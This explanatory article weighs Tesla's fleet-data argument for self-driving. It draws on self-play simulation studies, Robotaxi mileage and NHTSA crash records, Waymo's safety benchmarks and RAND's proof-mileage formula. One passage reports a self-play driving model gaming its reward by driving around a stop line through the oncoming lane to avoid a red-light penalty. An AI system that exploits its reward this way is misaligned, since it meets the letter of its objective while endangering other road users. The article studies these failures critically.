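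The simulator covers about 107 million miles a day on a single machine with eight graphics chips, close to the 130 million that Tesla's fleet drives. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million kilometers, the run cost less than $8,000. The software also skipped up to 80% of the training examples because the model had little left to learn from them.

The model beat the best previous results on three standard benchmarks, two of them built from recordings of real traffic. In one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the model's fault. In simulated traffic made up only of copies of itself, all set to prioritize safety, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. Human drivers are much less predictable than these copies, so the figure is weak evidence of how safely the model would drive on real streets.

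The simulator also gave Apple's model the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby vehicles, with some added noise, so the model did not have to work these out from camera images. That work is a large part of the problem for a company that relies on cameras alone. The researchers acknowledge that sensing would need much closer modeling.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. Their models scored 17 to 30 out of 100 on three sets of simulated routes, compared with 92 to 99 for Apple's. Their models were about a tenth the size of Apple's and trained on at most 630 simulated years of driving, while Apple's trained on 9,500.

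The reward caused some of the failures. The model lost points for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the model sometimes went around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers examined. The model also had no reward for yielding at stop lines, and hiding the lines from it changed who gave way in only one of 63 test scenes. Imitating human drivers would have taught it something about both rules. Apple's model rarely ran red lights even though its reward seems very similar, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain the difference.

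### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving models trained only against copies of themselves can develop habits that work among the copies but confuse people, such as squeezing through narrow gaps at speed. To prevent this, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a small imitation model on human driving and penalized the self-play model for straying too far from it, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They gave each self-play model about 63 years of simulated experience, tested it on 10,000 nine-second scenes with replayed human traffic, and compared it with a leading imitation method that also had some fine-tuning in simulation.

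| Training method | Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 30 hours | 3.3% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a human guide | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a human guide | 30 hours | 0.8% |

In the imitation rows, the collision rate halved between 30 hours and 52 days of recordings, which supports the idea that more recordings make a model drive better. Halving it took about 42 times the data, an exponent of roughly −0.19, which is almost the same as Zheng and colleagues found for prediction error. With self-play, going from 30 minutes to 30 hours of data made no clear difference.

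The method used more real data than the headline "30 minutes", because the simulated scenes took their maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. But starting positions are far easier to collect than examples of expert driving, and a few cars could record plenty of them. The guided model also left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for self-play alone, and its at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenes.

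### Simulating what the cameras see

Rowe and colleagues used self-play to train a model that drives from camera images. They started with a very simple drawn world, in which vehicles are boxes and lanes are strips. They first trained a teacher model that received exact positions. A second model then drove from the simple pictures while the teacher corrected it, and finally learned to treat real camera images in the same way. Their best version scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, against 35.7 for the same design trained by imitation. It did worse in the most hostile traffic, where it tended to yield and get stuck, but it hit things at a lower speed, averaging 2.0 meters per second against 5.3.

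The simple images render about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM's realistic ones, but they leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting, which are among the things a camera-only car most needs to handle. The last step of training still needed real images matched to simulated ones, and the simulated scenes started from about 1,900 hours of recordings.

Learned simulators, such as the one Tesla trains on its own video, are meant to produce those missing details. *SimScale* (2025) uses simulated versions of real scenes, including examples of a car recovering from a bad position. In Rowe and colleagues' comparison, adding its data raised an imitation model's score from 48.3 to 54.7 on a benchmark that partly tests recovery. In HUGSIM, the driving score rose from 35.7 to 38.1, but the car completed less of its route. *SimScale* lists cost and realism as the remaining limits on using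 such simulators for self-play.

Tesla's simulator, unlike Apple's, can in principle both show the driving model a realistic street and make it deal with the results of its own mistakes. The simulator's realism depends on the video it was trained on, so training on thousands of clips of ladders falling off trucks should make a simulated falling ladder more believable. Tesla hasn't published a test of how much this practice improves its driving, or of whether a simulator trained on a thousandth of the video would be much worse.

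### How the fleet-data argument fares

Millions of cars very likely record more rare events than a few thousand can. The advantage is greatest for strange objects, unusual weather and odd road layouts, which engineers may not think to put in a simulator. It is smaller for merges, cut-ins and awkward junctions, because self-play produces those in huge numbers.

A model that learns by imitation drives better when it trains on more recordings, but more recordings of ordinary driving help only slightly. Because of compounding errors and causal confusion, a model can benefit more from a different kind of data than from a larger amount. Lu and colleagues improved their model more by adding a simple penalty for near misses than by training on 160 times as many clips. Driver interventions are also a different kind of data, and Tesla's customers give it a real lead in collecting them.

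The premise that small companies can't get comparable data any other way now looks the weakest. An eight-chip machine can simulate nearly as many miles of driving among other road users as Tesla's fleet produces, and half an hour of human driving data may be enough to keep the trained model from driving too strangely. Companies still need real recordings to teach a model to recognize what the cameras see, and nobody has shown how many. All of these studies tested their models in simulation, so they can't show whether a company with a small fleet could put a safe car on the road.

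## Driverless service as a test of the fleet-data argument

Waymo built its driverless taxi service with a small fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. Tesla's customers have driven more than 50 times as far on FSD. Both companies now carry passengers without human supervision. If fleet miles decide how well a driving model performs, Tesla's unsupervised cars should drive better than Waymo's.

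### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla opened Robotaxi in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, but progress was slow. In March, Electrek (2026) reported that only one car at a time was running without a monitor, in a small part of the Austin service area. Electrek later counted 14. Tesla had billions of miles of customers' FSD driving to draw on, yet Texas had by then authorized only 42 of its robotaxis, compared with 577 for Waymo and 317 for Avride, a smaller competitor.

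Then the service grew very fast.

| Date in 2026 | Total miles without a safety monitor |
|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 |
| September 3 | Over 1 million |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million |
| October 18 | About 3.1 million |
| December 2 | 10 million |

The end-of-September figure is an outside count by Motorhead, and the others come from Tesla. The October figure is from Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report, as summarized in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether the 10 million "autonomous" miles include supervised ones. They probably include few. Tesla's driverless cars were covering about 80,000 miles a day in mid-October, and the whole service was covering about 230,000 in early December. At those rates, the six weeks in between would add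 roughly 7 million miles to the October total.

By December, Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis, according to the tracking site that Kothari cites. More than 1,000 Cybercabs are registered in Texas, and the Austin service area has grown from about 272 square miles earlier this year to 689, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). Enthusiasts have found that the cars don't accept rides everywhere in that area. The Cybercab began paid rides on September 3 and carries passengers in Austin and Dallas. Tesla plans to add Miami on December 10.

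In October, Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week against Waymo's 406,000. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) noted that he was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for the spring, and that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles nationally. Waymo's national lead has since shrunk to about 2.4 times, based on its 3.9 million miles a week in the spring and Tesla's roughly 1.6 million in December. The lead is somewhat larger if Waymo has kept growing.

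### Crashes in the federal files

Motorhead counted 43 Robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's files between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor on board and 24 without. It concludes that crashes rose faster than miles driven, but Tesla's mileage figures suggest that, for the driverless cars, crashes rose more slowly than miles.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Driverless miles, roughly | Miles per crash |
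|---|---|---|---|
| To late July | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August | 9 | 620,000 | 69,000 |
| September | 6 | Just under 1 million | 160,000 |

The counts are small and Tesla has a history of reporting late, so September's figure may get worse. But these numbers don't support the claim that the driverless cars were becoming less safe.

A remote operator was driving the car in five of the 43 crashes, three of which have happened since January 22. In four of the five, according to the written narratives, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took control. Tesla still reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five, and it left the remote-operator field blank in two. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

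The J3016 standard distinguishes between remote assistance, in which a person advises the software, and remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes. Motorhead accepts that remote driving doesn't disqualify a car from Level 4. For the fleet-data argument, the collisions are weak evidence about the model's driving because a person was at the controls, but the fact that the model got stuck does count against it. The files can't be used to determine how often the model gets stuck, because a remote operator who frees the car without a collision has nothing to report.

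Tesla claimed in its October safety report that its robotaxis had injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. But Motorhead found a driverless crash from August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla may have left out injuries it couldn't confirm or crashes that others caused, or the news brief may have misreported the claim. Over three million miles, one injury noticeably changes the injury rate.

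NHTSA opened two reviews of the service in the autumn. The first, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), began on the day Cybercab rides started. US carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the federal safety standards, some of which assume that a car has pedals, a steering wheel and mirrors. The Cybercab has none of these, and NHTSA wants to know to what extent Tesla decided for itself that certain standards didn't apply. The audit concerns the car's equipment, so its outcome will provide little evidence of how well the software drives.

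The school-zone review bears more directly on the software. In September, a petitioner sent NHTSA three video links and alleged that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition, which lists no crashes or injuries. A model trained to copy human drivers could plausibly have learned to speed near schools from them, but three videos can't establish the cause.

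### Why raw crash rates mislead

In February 2026, Fortune divided Tesla's estimated 800,000 paid miles by its first 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's figures, human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often. Compared with NHTSA's figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, their crash rate is more than eight times as high, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), though EVXL acknowledges that the benchmarks aren't a perfect match.

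Company reports of ADS crashes are a very poor match for police crash reports, because companies have to report far smaller crashes than people report to the police. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* describes five of Tesla's 14 crashes. In two, the car backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph. In another, it collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph, and in a fourth, it was standing still when it and a bus collided. Only the fifth, into a fixed object at 17 mph, sounds like a crash a driver would normally report. In the IIHS study of Level 4 cars, only 22% of the crashes were serious enough that a driver would normally report them. Waymo found that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

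The 500,000-mile figure also seems to count crashes when it should count vehicles in crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but the average vehicle was in a crash every 304,000 miles, which is the figure comparable to a company's crash reports.

If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, that is about three crashes, or one every 260,000 miles, close to the average vehicle's record. With only three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 90,000 miles to one per 1.3 million miles, approximately. The 22% is also rough because it comes from years when companies had to report more minor contacts.

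The early crash record has a large bias in Tesla's favor. All 14 crashes happened while the service still relied on safety monitors, whose whole job, Electrek stresses, was to prevent crashes. Like FSD's collision rate, the early record doesn't measure how the software would have performed alone.

Fault and location distort the comparison too. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in many of these another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi that matched the local drivers in both cities would look more than three times as dangerous in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

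### Waymo's record

Waymo's method deals with several of these problems. It compares the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

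Waymo's safety figures come from the company itself, but outsiders can check them because Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the identification numbers of the crashes it counted. Its researchers have also published their method in peer-reviewed journals. Their study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

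The best independent evidence is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS made its own judgment of which crashes a person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. Waymo's later data for Austin, covering 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

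The benchmark for injuries includes an upward adjustment for unreported crashes. Removing it lowers the reduction from 82% to about 74%, so most of the reduction remains. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in 15-year-old cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to make a benchmark of sober drivers. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of MIT, who wrote early in 2026 that it was still unknown whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That now seems too skeptical for injury crashes and the average driver, but it is still fair for a comparison with a sober professional in a new car.

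Waymo has had failures too. It recalled its software in early 2024 after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed through Phoenix. It recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because they could hit gates and chains, and recalled its software again that December because cars had passed stopped school buses. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today points out that such incidents rarely appear in the federal crash data, so Waymo's statistics don't reflect them.

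A pickup towed at an odd angle is a rare sight that a fleet of millions of cars would have recorded many times, so the recalls give the fleet-data argument some support. But Waymo's injury rate was already far below that of human drivers while the company was still finding rare situations that its cars handled badly.

### How many miles a proof takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far a driverless fleet must drive to prove that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose that a fleet has the death rate λ per mile and that deaths occur independently. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

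e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, this chance must be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below the human rate, takes about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo had almost reached 275 million miles by the end of June, and at its spring pace would have reached about 360 million by early December. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The formula counts fatal crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo hasn't passed this test either.

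Tesla's 10 million driverless miles are less than 4% of the distance needed. At its December pace, Tesla would need about three more years without a death, or much less time if the service keeps growing as it has since the summer. The 15 billion miles driven on FSD don't count toward the total because a human was supervising.

Crashes that are more common than deaths give an answer much sooner. The table applies the same formula to Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

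| Outcome | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |

By this measure, Tesla's October report is favorable to the company. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over the same 3.1 million miles. At that rate, the chance of having none would be about one in 8,000. Even with one injury, as Motorhead's count suggests, the record would be clearly better than Tesla's estimate for human drivers. That estimate looks reasonable, since Waymo's benchmark for Austin would give about ten.

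The record can't yet show whether Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla's cars would have had about two on average, with about a one-in-eight chance of having none. Over 10 million miles, Waymo's rate would produce about seven injury crashes and the human rate nearly 30. Tesla's reports for the autumn should therefore show fairly clearly which of the two rates its own is closer to, if it counts injuries the way Waymo does.

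### Sensors, maps and remote staff

Even a clear result from comparing Tesla's and Waymo's driverless services wouldn't isolate the effect of fleet data, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and use detailed maps that the company prepares in advance. Waymo doesn't have to sell its cars to the public, so it can afford a more powerful computer in each one. Both companies rely on remote staff, though Tesla's have sometimes driven the cars directly.

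Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in California before it got its commercial driverless permit there, while Tesla has logged 562 there since 2016, according to EVXL. A large part of Waymo's head start therefore comes from years of supervised testing that Tesla never did in that form. A company can expand its service quickly because its software is good or because it accepts more risk, and the size of its service area doesn't show which.

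Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls growing a driver-assistance system into full autonomy a "false summit", because a system can look nearly finished under human supervision when most of the work remains. This would explain Tesla's late start, and Tesla's path through 2026 partly supports it. Although FSD was already in wide use, Tesla needed over six months to get from its first car without a monitor to its first million driverless miles. But it added the next nine million in three months, which is faster than one would normally expect if Waymo were right.

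Tesla answers that its approach is cheaper and spreads faster. When the company announced its first 380,000 driverless miles in July, Ashok Elluswamy said experts had always claimed that self-driving needed lidar, radar and detailed maps. "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras," he said, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Tesla added that its driverless mileage had been growing by double digits every week for months.

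The cost argument is strong if the safety record holds up. A company that can build a robotaxi for about the price of an ordinary car can put many more of them on the road. But lidar has become much cheaper, and many new electric cars in China have it, so the advantage may shrink. The speed argument is also partly right. Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million test miles on public roads, and Tesla reached 10 million about a year and a half after Robotaxi opened. However, Tesla started after a competitor had shown that the technology worked, while the technology barely existed when Waymo started.

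Neither reply is specifically about data, since a cheap car that can drive in many cities could succeed because of a good simulator, a better training method or a simpler design.

### Results that would count

The fairest comparison available is in Austin, where Tesla and Waymo both now drive hundreds of thousands of miles a week on the same streets, in the same weather and among the same human drivers. Both report their crashes to NHTSA. If Tesla's injury and airbag crashes per mile there match Waymo's after 20 or 30 million miles, with few cases of remote driving, that would be good evidence for the fleet-data argument. Tesla would have reached the same safety with fewer sensors and probably a weaker computer, and data from customers' cars would be a leading candidate for what made up the difference. The evidence would be stronger still if Tesla's cars did equally well in cities where it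 had done little local testing.

The opposite result would be harder to interpret. If Tesla's rate stayed well above Waymo's, its supporters could blame the missing lidar and still believe the data is valuable. But they could no longer claim that the data decides the outcome, because more than 50 times as many miles would have failed to make up for a few missing sensors.

If Avride or Zoox reached Waymo's injury rate with a smaller fleet of a few hundred cars, or a carmaker did so with software trained on a supplier's data, the argument's third premise, that nobody else can get comparable recordings, would be wrong in practice. Waymo's record already contradicts the strongest form of that premise. A weaker form, that fleet data lets a company reach the same safety at lower cost and in more places, is unresolved, and Tesla's miles in 2027 will be the first large body of evidence on it.
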